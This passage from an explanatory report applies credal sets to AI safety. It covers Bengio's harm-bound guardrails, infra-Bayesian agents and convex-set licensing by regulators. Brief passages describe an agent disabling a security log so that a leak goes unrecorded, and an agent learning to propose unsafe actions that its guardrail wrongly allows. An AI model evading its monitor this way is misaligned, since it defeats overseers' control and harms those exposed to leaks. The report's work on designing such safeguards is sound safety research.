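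When the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable values, the default determines both the decision and who must provide evidence to change it. Suppose the specification requires human review unless another option is better for every *p* in the estimated range. Full release fails this test because it is worse for any *p* above 0.0044, so anyone who wants it must produce enough evidence to bring the upper end of the range below that figure. If full release is the default instead, the same evidence leaves it in place, because release with review is worse for any *p* below 0.0044. Anyone who wants review must then show that *p* is higher.

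The earlier rule, which accepts a system only if the whole range lies below the limit, corresponds to the first of these defaults. Here the limit for a full release would be 0.0044. A stricter default isn't always more restrictive in practice. If the vendor made "no release" the default, it could still release the agent with review, because doing so is better than no release at every *p* in the range.

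Levi's own theory includes a default with two steps. The first keeps only the E-admissible options, and the second chooses among them by other considerations, such as the security of the worst outcome. If the vendor measures security by the lowest expected value, this leads to release with review, the same choice as Γ-maximin. The order of the steps matters with Troffaes's coin. Γ-maximin alone leads to bet 5, but Levi's first step removes that bet, and the second then leads to bet 3.

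Another default is to pass the remaining options to a person, which works only if there are few of them. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) proposes rules that return at most a fixed number of options, chosen to keep regret low. With a maximum of two, the minimax version would have the vendor's managers choose between full release and release with review. A longer shortlist can leave out an option that was on a shorter one. In one of the paper's examples with five options, the best shortlist of one is the fourth option, but the best shortlist of two is the first and second.

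### A language model that commits by interval dominance

A chatbot that answers thousands of questions can't wait for a person to settle each one. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use interval dominance to decide when a language model should answer. They train five adapters (small sets of extra weights) on top of one fixed model, each with different settings and a different random resample of the training data. Each adapter gives every possible answer a probability, and the lowest and highest of the five are the answer's lower and upper probabilities. The model commits to an answer whose lower probability is above every other answer's upper probability. If there is no such answer, the model drops any answer whose upper probability is below another answer's lower probability and presents the rest.

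The usual practice is to average the adapters, but, as with the two security experts earlier, an average hides whether they agree.

For multiple-choice questions, the rule needs only the first token of the answer. Open-ended answers are harder because the adapters may produce the same answer but write it differently. In one example, the model reads a passage about Diwali and is asked what families make for the event. The five adapters give the token "special" probabilities from 0.029 to 0.938, largely because some of them favor a capitalized version. The rule can't commit to an answer from these token probabilities, so the method also generates the likely complete answers, uses the adapters to judge which ones mean the same thing, and adds up the probabilities of those that do. Any probability belonging to answers it never generated counts towards the upper probability of every meaning. The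 five answers to the Diwali question form a single meaning with a lower probability of 0.776, and the model correctly commits to it.

Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the three.

| Questions | Share answered with a commitment | Right when committed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 73% to 91% | 90% to 98% |
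| About a passage (CoQA) | 31% to 48% | 91% to 96% |
| The same, with a corrupted passage | 4% to 8% | 22% to 33% |
| Trivia without a passage (TriviaQA) | 24% to 46% | 95% to 96% |
| Trivia with a passage (TriviaQA) | 1% to 6% | 94% to 100% |

The fall from 31–48% to 4–8% is the most useful result, because nobody told the model that the passages were corrupted or tuned a threshold. However, the few remaining commitments were mostly wrong. The rule in the last row is so cautious that it is almost useless, mainly because the adapters format their answers differently.

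Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from having five adapters, not from keeping their probabilities separate. The researchers ranked questions by confidence and scored the most confident 80%. On CoQA, Gemma-2-9B got 79.5% of these right when the questions were ranked by the plain model's uncertainty, 84.5% when ranked by the average of the five adapters, and 85.0% when ranked by the lower probability. On trivia with a passage, averaging did slightly better than the lower probability for two of the models and clearly better for the third. Interval dominance adds a rule for when to stop answering. Even when the researchers set the averaged adapters' threshold to give as many answers on intact passages as interval dominance did, the averaged adapters answered more than twice as many questions with corrupted passages on Gemma.

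The ranges are only as reliable as the adapters that produce them. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers sorted answers into 30 groups by confidence and compared each group's accuracy with its average range. Accuracy was inside the range in 24 groups and below it in the other six, so the ranges erred only by being overconfident. Adding adapters can only widen the ranges. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, going from two adapters to five cut first-token commitments from 39% to 27%. But because all five share one underlying model, they can all make the same mistake if the model learned it before the adapters were trained.

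Agreement among the adapters also doesn't show whether a request is safe. Gemma committed on 97% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones. When it committed on a harmful request, it refused, as its safety training had taught every adapter to do. A company therefore couldn't use low commitment as a warning that a request is dangerous.

Interval dominance has no threshold to set, but in practice it has a default of about 1/2. An answer with a lower probability above 1/2 always dominates the rest, since no distribution can give any other answer as much as 1/2, and the rule commits almost only in these cases. Manchingal and colleagues compare it with Γ-maximin for a model that gains 1 for a right answer, loses κ for a wrong one and gets 0 for not committing. Γ-maximin commits when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ), which is 1/2 when κ is 1. At that threshold, the two rules differed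 on only nine of 2,250 open-ended questions. Using interval dominance is therefore nearly the same as setting the loss for a wrong answer equal to the gain for a right one.

A company can specify a different penalty for errors. On CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 54% of questions with 93% accuracy when the penalty for a wrong answer was half the reward for a right one, and 16% with 100% accuracy when the penalty was four times the reward. If the penalty for a harmful action by the office agent were 100 times the reward for a safely completed task, the agent should act only when the lower bound on the probability of a safe result was at least 100/101, or about 0.99.

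## Can an AI system use bounds on harm to choose its own actions?

So far, people have used a range of estimates to decide whether to accept an agent or how to release it. Software inside the system could apply similar reasoning by calculating an upper bound on the probability of harm for each action the office agent proposes, and blocking the action if the bound is above 0.001. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests before release are only spot checks, whereas a guardrail of this kind would evaluate each action in context.

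A bound on harm depends on the system's hypotheses about the world, and all of them may be wrong. Bengio's team assumes that one of the hypotheses is right. A theory called infra-Bayesianism is meant to require a weaker assumption.

### A cautious but plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The average estimate of harm will be too low if that member is in a minority who expect more harm than the rest. The highest estimate can't be too low, but in practice hypotheses are not all equally plausible, and some very unlikely ones predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore look for a hypothesis that predicts a lot of harm and still fits the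 data reasonably well.

Suppose the office agent is about to send a file that someone requested, and its guardrail has four hypotheses about how often requests like this one are fraudulent. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is how likely it is given the data so far.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.0002 | 0.00014 |
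| B | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.00010 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.00016 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00040 |

The products add up to 0.0008, which is the average probability of harm, so a guardrail that used the average would let the agent send the file. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the hypothesis with the largest product, which is D, and use its probability of harm, 0.02. This is far above the limit, so their guardrail would block the action.

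Their Proposition 3.3 justifies this choice when the data are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior probability. From then on, another hypothesis can have a larger product than the true one only if it assigns a higher probability to harm, so the chosen hypothesis can't underestimate the danger. The proposition gives no figure for how much data is enough.

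### The candidate set

What an agent sees next depends on what it has just done, so its data are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. The hypotheses they keep form the candidate set, and the bound is the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in that set.

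| α | Hypotheses kept | Bound on harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.0005 | Allow |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 0.002 | Block |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 0.02 | Block |

The mixtures of the hypotheses in the set form a credal set, and the bound is the upper probability of harm over it. The guardrail therefore applies this report's rule for accepting a system, but to one action at a time. A guardrail with a large α can be less cautious than a plain average. With α at 0.1, for example, the set of hypotheses no longer includes D, so the bound is lower than the average of 0.0008.

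By Proposition 4.5, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never too low, at any step or for any action. If the four hypotheses started out equally likely and δ is 0.05, the guarantee requires α to be below 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, which is true only in the last row of the table. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and the same δ, α must be below about 0.00005.

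The proof depends on how far the posterior probability of the true hypothesis can fall by chance. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 80% of the time. Both hypotheses start at 1/2. If the coin lands heads, the probability of the true hypothesis falls to 0.385, and if it lands tails, it rises to 0.714. The reciprocals are 2.6 and 1.4, and their average is 2, the same as the reciprocal of the starting probability. In general, as long as the data come from the true hypothesis, this reciprocal never rises on average. A positive quantity with that property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior probability. As long as it stays above that level, the true hypothesis remains in the candidate set.

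The guarantee covers the whole run, so it still holds however often the system checks the bound, which isn't true of ordinary confidence bounds.

Unlike robust Bayesian analysis, the method starts from one precise prior and forms a set only later, when the guardrail drops the hypotheses that the data have made implausible. The prior therefore still matters a great deal. With a million equally likely hypotheses instead of 1,024, α would have to be below 0.00000005. The designer also has to assume a minimum prior probability for the true hypothesis, because nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

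Keeping a set of hypotheses, instead of averaging over them, can help a guardrail block tampering. Suppose one hypothesis defines harm as a leak, and another defines it as the security log recording a leak. As long as the log works, no data can distinguish the two. An agent that disabled the log would look harmless under the second definition. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, both hypotheses very probably stay in the set until the log first fails. If the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

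### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" that give random rewards. There were ten arms, each with ten features that could be present or absent. A hidden list specified which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of listed features it had. There were only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, so the agent could calculate its posterior over them exactly. An episode lasted up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The arms with the highest average rewards were therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

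The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails. Two used the bounds from Propositions 3.3 and 4.5, one used the average probability of harm, and one "cheated" by using the true probability. Each blocked any arm whose estimated probability of exploding was above a cut-off.

With α close to 0, the candidate-set guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about as restrictive. With α close to 1, the candidate-set guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, it usually underestimated the danger when α was large, because a large α makes the set small. At the start, when all 1,024 hypotheses are equally likely, the set contains 1/α hypotheses, rounded down, so with α at 0.5 the guardrail would use only two, chosen arbitrarily.

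For middling values of α, the candidate set did about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Those values are far above 0.00005, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. When α was small enough for real caution, the agent could hardly act. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the candidate set to an average in practice.

Small risks also added up. With a cut-off of 0.1 per action, explosions were common even under the guardrail that used the true probability of harm. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of 25-step episodes would end in one.

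### When the true hypothesis is missing

Both propositions assume that the system assigns the true hypothesis a prior probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a fair coin to show what can happen otherwise. The system assigns prior probability to only two hypotheses, that the coin favors heads and that it favors tails by the same amount. The posterior then swings back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each wrong hypothesis in turn.

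A posterior that does settle can be more dangerous. In the earlier office example, one task in 1,000 contained a trap, and the agent did harm on 10% of those. Suppose every hypothesis in the guardrail assumes that all tasks are equally risky. As data accumulate, the posterior will settle on the overall harm rate of 0.0002, and the guardrail will allow tasks with traps, where the true probability of harm is 100 times the limit. More data will only concentrate the posterior further on that rate. Bengio and colleagues note that, when the true hypothesis is missing, the posterior from independent data can still concentrate on the hypotheses closest to it. Here the closest hypothesis gives the right average but greatly underestimates the risk of tasks with traps.

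*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, argues that the assumption that a correct hypothesis is on the list makes the guarantee circular. To confirm the assumption, someone would have to check that the system's model of the world is accurate wherever harm is possible, and anyone who could do that would already have most of what the guarantee was meant to provide. The note praises the paper for stating the assumption openly, but says that no weaker guarantee remains if the assumption is false.

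That describes the theorem correctly, but the bound can still hold as long as one hypothesis in the set is at least as pessimistic as the truth, even if that hypothesis is wrong about everything else. A designer could permanently keep a few pessimistic hypotheses in the set, but this would block more actions, and the designer would still have to think of the danger.

Another response is to make the list of hypotheses so long that the true one must be on it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow any causal model that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code, and give longer descriptions lower prior probabilities. They argue that this covers every known scientific model. But using this list with the candidate set would require an extremely small α. If each extra bit of length halves the prior probability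 and the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, α would need about 300 zeros after the decimal point.

The 2026 proposal's guardrail uses a single estimate of the probability of harm, averaged over hypotheses, instead of a candidate set. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise that probability too much compared with saying nothing. Bengio and colleagues say the resulting safety is relative to what the data support and doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data. In the earlier table, the average would have allowed the file to be sent even though hypothesis D was still possible.

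In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest a third approach as an open problem. They would like bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people reason cautiously about what could go wrong without modelling the whole world. Infra-Bayesianism starts from hypotheses that are partial in this way.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy presented infra-Bayesianism as a solution to the problem of the missing hypothesis. Kosoy described it the same way in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

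The problem is especially hard when the world contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. If one player uses such a strategy, the other is trying to learn a strategy outside the class it assumed. An office agent and a fraudster who study each other could easily end up in this position, and enlarging the class would not necessarily help.

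In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a credal set. For the office agent, one hypothesis might be that requests from known clients lead to harm at a rate between 0 and 0.0005, with no prediction about requests from strangers. This hypothesis can be true even if the fraudster's strategy is too complicated for the agent to represent. The agent picks the option with the best worst-case expected value, as under Γ-maximin.

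The agent still has to learn which hypothesis is true, and the theory measures the agent's success by regret. Suppose sending a file directly is worth 1 − 1,000*h*, where *h* is the probability of harm, and asking a manager first is worth 0.2.

| True hypothesis | Sending is worth at least | Asking is worth | Best guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of 0 to 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
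| Harm rate of 0 to 0.005 | −4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Write V* for the best guaranteed value under the true hypothesis. The regret over *T* tasks is

*T* × V* − the expected total value the agent obtains.

If the narrower hypothesis is true and the actual harm rate is 0.0001, sending is worth 0.9 per task, but the theory's benchmark for the agent is 0.5. The agent has to do nearly as well as someone would expect to do if they knew which hypothesis was true and assumed the worst harm rate it allows.

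This makes the assumption easier to satisfy but can weaken the guarantee. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, so one could always include it, but its guarantee is nearly useless. The agent benefits only from true hypotheses that rule something out. Whenever the narrower hypothesis in the table is true, the wider one is also true, and the agent's guarantee comes from the narrower one.

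### How fast such an agent learns

Kosoy showed in earlier work that an agent can keep its regret over *T* tasks to about √*T* for a large class of these problems. Leaving aside constants, that is an average loss of 0.01 per task over 10,000 tasks and 0.001 per task over a million. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, extends the theory to problems in which the agent's situation changes as it acts. In one kind of problem it covers, a hypothesis gives a recommended action for each situation and a minimum expected value, if the agent takes that action, for some combination of the reward and what happens next. The hypothesis makes no prediction about any other action. Each minimum is a single lower prevision, or one line across the triangle of distributions from the first section.

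Neither result shows that a computer could do the learning in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak prove that it can in one special case, where the set of options and the set of outcomes are each a ball and the hypotheses are linear equations. Their first algorithm had a regret of about *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, or 10,000 over a million. The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, reduced this to about √*T*, or 1,000.

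Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for solving it would also solve a huge range of problems that have no known fast method. For example, this happens if the outcomes form a simplex, as the three outcomes in the triangle do, instead of a ball. In most of the hard cases, even an agent that already knew the true hypothesis would struggle to find the best option. However, if there are only a few options, a standard bandit algorithm learns efficiently.

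### What the offset adds to a credal set

A general infra-Bayesian hypothesis contains slightly more than a credal set. Each member has a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*, and it values a payoff *f* at

λ × (expected value of *f* under μ) + *b*.

If every member has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, the lowest value over the set is an ordinary lower prevision. The offset matters once the agent learns something, because it accounts for what the agent's plan would have been worth in the situations that the new information ruled out.

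The earlier monitor example shows why this is useful. The monitor flagged a fifth of tasks, the overall harm rate was 0.0009, and using the agent was worth 1 − 1,000*h* per task. The best plan was to ignore the flags, but someone who updated a credal set after seeing a flag gave that task to a person.

Suppose the plan is to use the agent on tasks without a flag. If the monitor catches every harmful task, that part of the plan is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If it catches none, the harm rate without a flag is 0.001125, and that part is worth 0.8 × (1 − 1.125) = −0.1. The values 0.8 and −0.1 are the offsets once a flag appears.

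| Harmful tasks that the monitor flags | Offset | Use the agent | Give the task to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | −0.7 + 0.8 = 0.1 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| None | −0.1 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |

The worst case is now 0.1 for using the agent and −0.1 for giving the task to a person, so an infra-Bayesian system sticks to the original plan. (Formal versions often require offsets of zero or more. Adding a constant to every payoff achieves this without changing the choice.)

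In the same example, the system lets the agent do a flagged task whose probability of harm could be as high as 0.0045, because the plan meets the company's limit on average. That is reasonable if the limit applies to the average task, but wrong if the limit applies to each task given everything known about that task.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning from rewards. The program stores only the corners of each set, since the lowest value always occurs at a corner. On four ordinary two-armed bandits, with precise beliefs, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

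In another test, one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, and an opponent might choose them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It beat Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm, so this test shows mainly that a badly chosen prior can make an agent perform worse.

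Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. With payoffs of 10 for the opaque box when filled and 1 for the other, leaving the second box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy, but it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

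The most informative test used two arms that paid 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Neither arm could lose anything in a "safe" world, but in a "risky" world the arm that paid more often also occasionally lost 1,000. The reported regrets (losses compared with an agent that knew everything about its world) imply 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, but used an ordinary prior for which arm paid more often. The Bayesian agents started with a fixed probability that the world was risky, which was sometimes badly wrong.

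| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a disaster | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These Bayesian agents always pulled the arm that looked best. Others used Thompson sampling, which adds some random exploration. The misinformed agents that used Thompson sampling did almost as badly, with disasters in 64.5% of runs.

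In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it avoided the better arm almost every time and earned about 30 of the 70 points available. Disasters occurred in 1.5% of the Bayesian agent's runs there and lowered its average score by 15 points per run, less than half of what the infra-Bayesian agent lost by being cautious.

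Always pulling the better arm gains 40 points per run in a safe world and loses 960 in a risky one, so it gains points on average only if fewer than 4% of worlds are risky. Someone who knew whether the true share was above or below 4% could choose well without knowing the exact number. The infra-Bayesian agent could not use that knowledge because its set allowed any share from 0 to 100%. A narrower set would have let it pull the better arm when the evidence justified it.

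All of these problems are tiny, with a handful of possible outcomes and actions that never change the agent's situation. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the experiments don't demonstrate the √*T* regret growth that the theory predicts elsewhere.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Both approaches need a true hypothesis on the list. The Bayesian harm bound needs a complete account of the data and of harm, while infra-Bayesianism can use a single true statement about part of the world. The charge of circularity is therefore weaker against infra-Bayesianism, though it still applies. An auditor could check a sample of requests from known clients to see whether the harm rate is plausibly below 0.0005, but no similar check could show that a model of everything the agent might encounter is correct.

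The harm bound offers a stronger kind of safety than low regret. If its assumptions hold, there is at least a 95% chance that the system never underestimates the harm from any action it considers, starting with the first. An agent with low regret can still cause serious harm, because it may have to make mistakes to learn. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm begins with an optimistic guess about the outcomes each option allows, and widens the guess when something unexpected happens. This is a sensible way to find good options when mistakes do little harm, but an office agent that used it to learn which addresses to trust would leak some files first.

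However, a guardrail can satisfy the harm bound by blocking everything. Regret includes lost usefulness as well as harm, so an infra-Bayesian agent can't meet its guarantee by refusing every task, unless the true hypothesis is so vague that refusing has the best guaranteed outcome. The harm bound suits irreversible actions, such as sending a confidential file, while regret is better suited to repeated choices with limited losses, such as which reminders to send.

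### Computation and lost usefulness

Neither Bengio and colleagues' guardrail nor infra-Bayesianism is ready to run an office agent. The exploding bandit had only 1,024 hypotheses, but a realistic guardrail would need a neural network to estimate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues say that estimating the candidate set is much harder, because the system has to search for pessimistic hypotheses that remain plausible. Errors in the estimate are also a risk, since an agent might learn to propose unsafe actions that the guardrail wrongly allows. Bengio expects more computing power to improve the estimates, so that safety would improve as systems grow. Infra-Bayesian agents face a different obstacle, because Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results apply even when the hypotheses have a short, exact description.

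Both can also make an agent useless by taking unlikely dangers seriously, and neither yet has a general limit on how much usefulness it gives up. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a similar idea for a Bayesian agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. The paper proves that the agent's average loss compared with the best mentor shrinks towards zero. It also proves that the agent, when acting on its own, won't cause any given kind of event that has a simple description unless a mentor has already caused one. A practical version would need approximations that a computer can run, which the paper leaves to future work.

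For the office agent, the mentor could be a manager who approves doubtful emails. A blocked action would then take a few minutes of the manager's time instead of ending the task, so the company could set a much smaller α. But if the guardrail referred almost every action to the manager, as it would have in the exploding bandit with α near 0, the manager would be doing most of the agent's work.

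## Can a regulator enforce a specification stated as a set of probabilities?

The tests described so far work best when everyone involved wants to know the truth. But a vendor that suspects its agent breaks the limit may prefer to hide it, and a regulator usually sees only samples of the agent's work. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study fees and payments under which every vendor who meets a requirement enters the market and every vendor who breaks it chooses to stay out. They prove that a regulator can set such fees and payments exactly when the distributions it *bans* form a credal set.

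Their approach is one of several proposals that make vendors prove compliance. One motive for such proposals, given in *Regulatory Markets* by Hadfield and Clark, is that written statutes, regulations and court decisions are a poor way to control AI systems.

### A license that pays according to the evidence

In the scheme Singh and colleagues study, a vendor pays an entry fee *C* and picks a license from a menu. The regulator then collects evidence about the vendor's system, such as how a randomly chosen task ended. The license specifies how much the vendor may earn given that evidence, from zero up to a cap *R* larger than *C*. One can think of this amount as the highest price the vendor may charge for its service.

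The menu has to meet two conditions:

- Obedience: no vendor who breaks the requirement can expect to earn more than *C* from any license on the menu.
- Feasibility: every vendor who meets the requirement can expect to earn more than *C* from at least one license.

Suppose the regulator requires office agents to have a harm rate below 0.001. It could charge a fee *C* for a license that pays nothing if a randomly chosen task ends in harm and *C*/0.999 otherwise. A vendor whose agent has a harm rate *h* expects to receive *C*(1 − *h*)/0.999, which is more than the fee exactly when *h* is below 0.001. At a harm rate of 0.0005, the vendor's expected profit is only 0.05% of the fee. Evidence from more tasks makes larger profits possible.

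### Why the banned set must be convex

By Theorem 3.5, a menu meeting both conditions exists if and only if the set of banned distributions is closed and convex. The triangle of outcomes from the first section can illustrate both halves of the proof.

For any license on any menu, a vendor's expected payment under a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of the payments under each. So if no license pays more than *C* in expectation under either distribution, none does under the mixture. On the triangle, each license has a straight break-even line, with the vendors it rewards on one side. The vendors that no license rewards lie on the other side of every line or exactly on it, so they form a closed, convex region. If the menu works perfectly, this region is the banned set.

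Suppose that the banned set is closed and convex and that a compliant vendor's distribution lies outside it. A straight line then separates the two, and it corresponds to a payoff whose expected value is higher under the vendor's distribution than under any distribution in the banned set. The regulator shrinks this payoff until it fits between zero and *R*, then shifts it so that the highest expected payoff under any banned distribution is exactly *C*. The compliant vendor therefore expects more than *C*. Repeating this for every compliant distribution gives the full menu of licenses. Instead of writing out the whole menu, the regulator can let vendors propose licenses and reject any whose expected payoff exceeds *C* under some banned distribution.

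The word "closed" is why the example uses "below 0.001" rather than "at most 0.001". With "at most 0.001", a license would have to reward a vendor exactly at the limit but not one even slightly above it, and no license can do that.

### Limits with one end and ranges with two

The following points about specifications written as ranges are inferences from the theorem. A one-sided limit passes the test. If two agents each do harm on at least 0.1% of tasks, so does any mixture of them. Any single limit on an expected value also passes, including the cap on the average cost of mistakes and the limit on the ratio of harm to refusals from the earlier section on consistency.

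A regulator usually can't enforce a range that has both a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the regulator wants the rate of needless refusals to be between 1% and 8%. One model never refuses, another refuses 16% of the time, and both are banned. A vendor who sends a random quarter of tasks to the second model and the rest to the first has a refusal rate of 4%, which is within the range. With one task as evidence, the expected payment of any license changes linearly with the refusal rate, so it can't be above *C* at 4% unless it is also above *C* at 0% or 16%. The regulator must therefore either reward a banned vendor or turn away a compliant one.

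### Is a mixture evasion?

Singh and colleagues describe mixing as a way to get around a rule without improving the underlying models. Whether that description is fair depends on the rule's purpose. If the regulator cares only about the total number of refusals, a vendor whose system refuses 4% of tasks has complied, however the system reaches that rate. A language model already picks its outputs at random, so also choosing randomly between two models changes nothing a customer could observe on a single task.

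The floor on refusals was meant to keep out agents that never refuse. The vendor's mixture meets that floor but still sends three quarters of the tasks to such an agent.

An average can hide a similar problem with harm limits, even though they pass the theorem's test. A vendor could give 10% of its customers an agent with a harm rate of 0.005 and the rest one with a rate of 0.0003. The average is 0.00077, which complies, but one customer in ten has an agent whose harm rate is five times the limit. A limit for each customer would prevent this. Likewise, a refusal range for each department would catch a vendor who used the model that never refuses for sales and the other for legal work, but not one who chose between the models at random within each department.

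The regulator can tell some mixtures apart by looking at more than one task per customer. Suppose a license's payout depends on two independent tasks from the same customer, as follows.

| Needless refusals in two tasks | Payment, as a multiple of the fee |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9992 |
| One | 1.0442 |
| Two | 0.0892 |

At a refusal rate *q*, the expected payment is 1 − (*q* − 0.01)(*q* − 0.08) times the fee, which is above the fee exactly when *q* is between 1% and 8%. A vendor who randomly chooses between the two models for each task expects 1.0012 times the fee, while one who assigns each customer to a single model expects only 0.9964 times the fee and so does not participate.

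The theorem still holds here if each pair of tasks counts as one piece of evidence. Its "only if" half therefore rules out less than it first appears to, because a range that can't be enforced with one task per customer can be enforceable with two, as long as the agent doesn't change between them. But the incentive is weak, since even an agent in the middle of the range expects a profit of only about 0.12% of the fee. A regulator would therefore want many more than two tasks.

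### Why checklists fail

Regulators often set several requirements at once, and a vendor who fails any of them is non-compliant. The banned set is then the union of the sets banned by each requirement. Singh and colleagues point out that a union of convex sets is typically not convex, so a regulator may be unable to enforce several requirements together even if it can enforce each one separately.

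Suppose harm must be below 0.1% and needless refusals below 8%.

| System | Harmful actions | Needless refusals | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.15% | 2% | No |
| Model B | 0.03% | 12% | No |
| Half of tasks to each | 0.09% | 7% | Yes |

A requirement on the worst-treated group of users has the same structure, since it is a list with one entry per group, and Singh and colleagues name worst-group accuracy among the measures that fail. A requirement that an agent meet its limit under every plausible mix of tasks also has this structure, which is awkward because the sections on testing gave good reasons for wanting such a requirement.

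The regulator can fall back on banning the convex hull, which is the banned set together with all mixtures of its members. No banned vendor then profits, but some compliant ones can't either. For the two limits above, a vendor's agent would have to satisfy

*h*/0.001 + *r*/0.08 < 1,

where *h* is its harm rate and *r* its refusal rate. An agent with a harm rate of 0.0006 and a refusal rate of 4% uses 60% of one allowance and 50% of the other, so the regulator would turn it away even though it meets both limits comfortably. Half of all the combinations that meet both limits are lost in this way. With three such limits it would be five sixths, and for the refusal range of 1% to 8% the hull contains every possible rate, so nobody could enter.

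A regulator who insists on obedience can't avoid this drawback. Singh and colleagues also prove that a license keeps out a banned set if and only if it keeps out the set's convex hull.

The regulator could allow more vendors to comply in two ways. It could replace the list with one combined limit, such as an average loss per task below 0.12, though vendors may then trade refusals against harm. Or, if the items on the list are separate markets, it could license vendors for each market separately, so that a vendor whose agent is too dangerous for legal work can still sell it to sales departments.

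### Licenses as hypothesis tests

The simplest license pays the full cap *R* if the agent passes a test and nothing otherwise. A banned vendor then expects to earn *R* times its chance of passing, so it stays out if the test's false-pass rate is at most *C*/*R*.

An agent at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the earlier test of 2,995 clean tasks, so entering bad agents can be profitable if the market is worth more than 20 times the fee. Singh and colleagues note that vendors then have a reason to submit many bad or borderline models. A higher fee deters these submissions but also discourages good vendors. An agent with a harm rate of 0.0005 has a 22% chance of passing, so its vendor will apply only if the fee is below 22% of the cap. To attract every compliant vendor, including those just inside the limit, while still deterring bad ones, the fee has to be exactly 5% of the cap.

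A vendor that knows its harm rate for certain and cares only about average earnings will always do best with this kind of all-or-nothing license. A vendor that is less sure, or can't afford to lose the fee, will want a license that pays something for a good but imperfect record.

### Licenses as a series of bets

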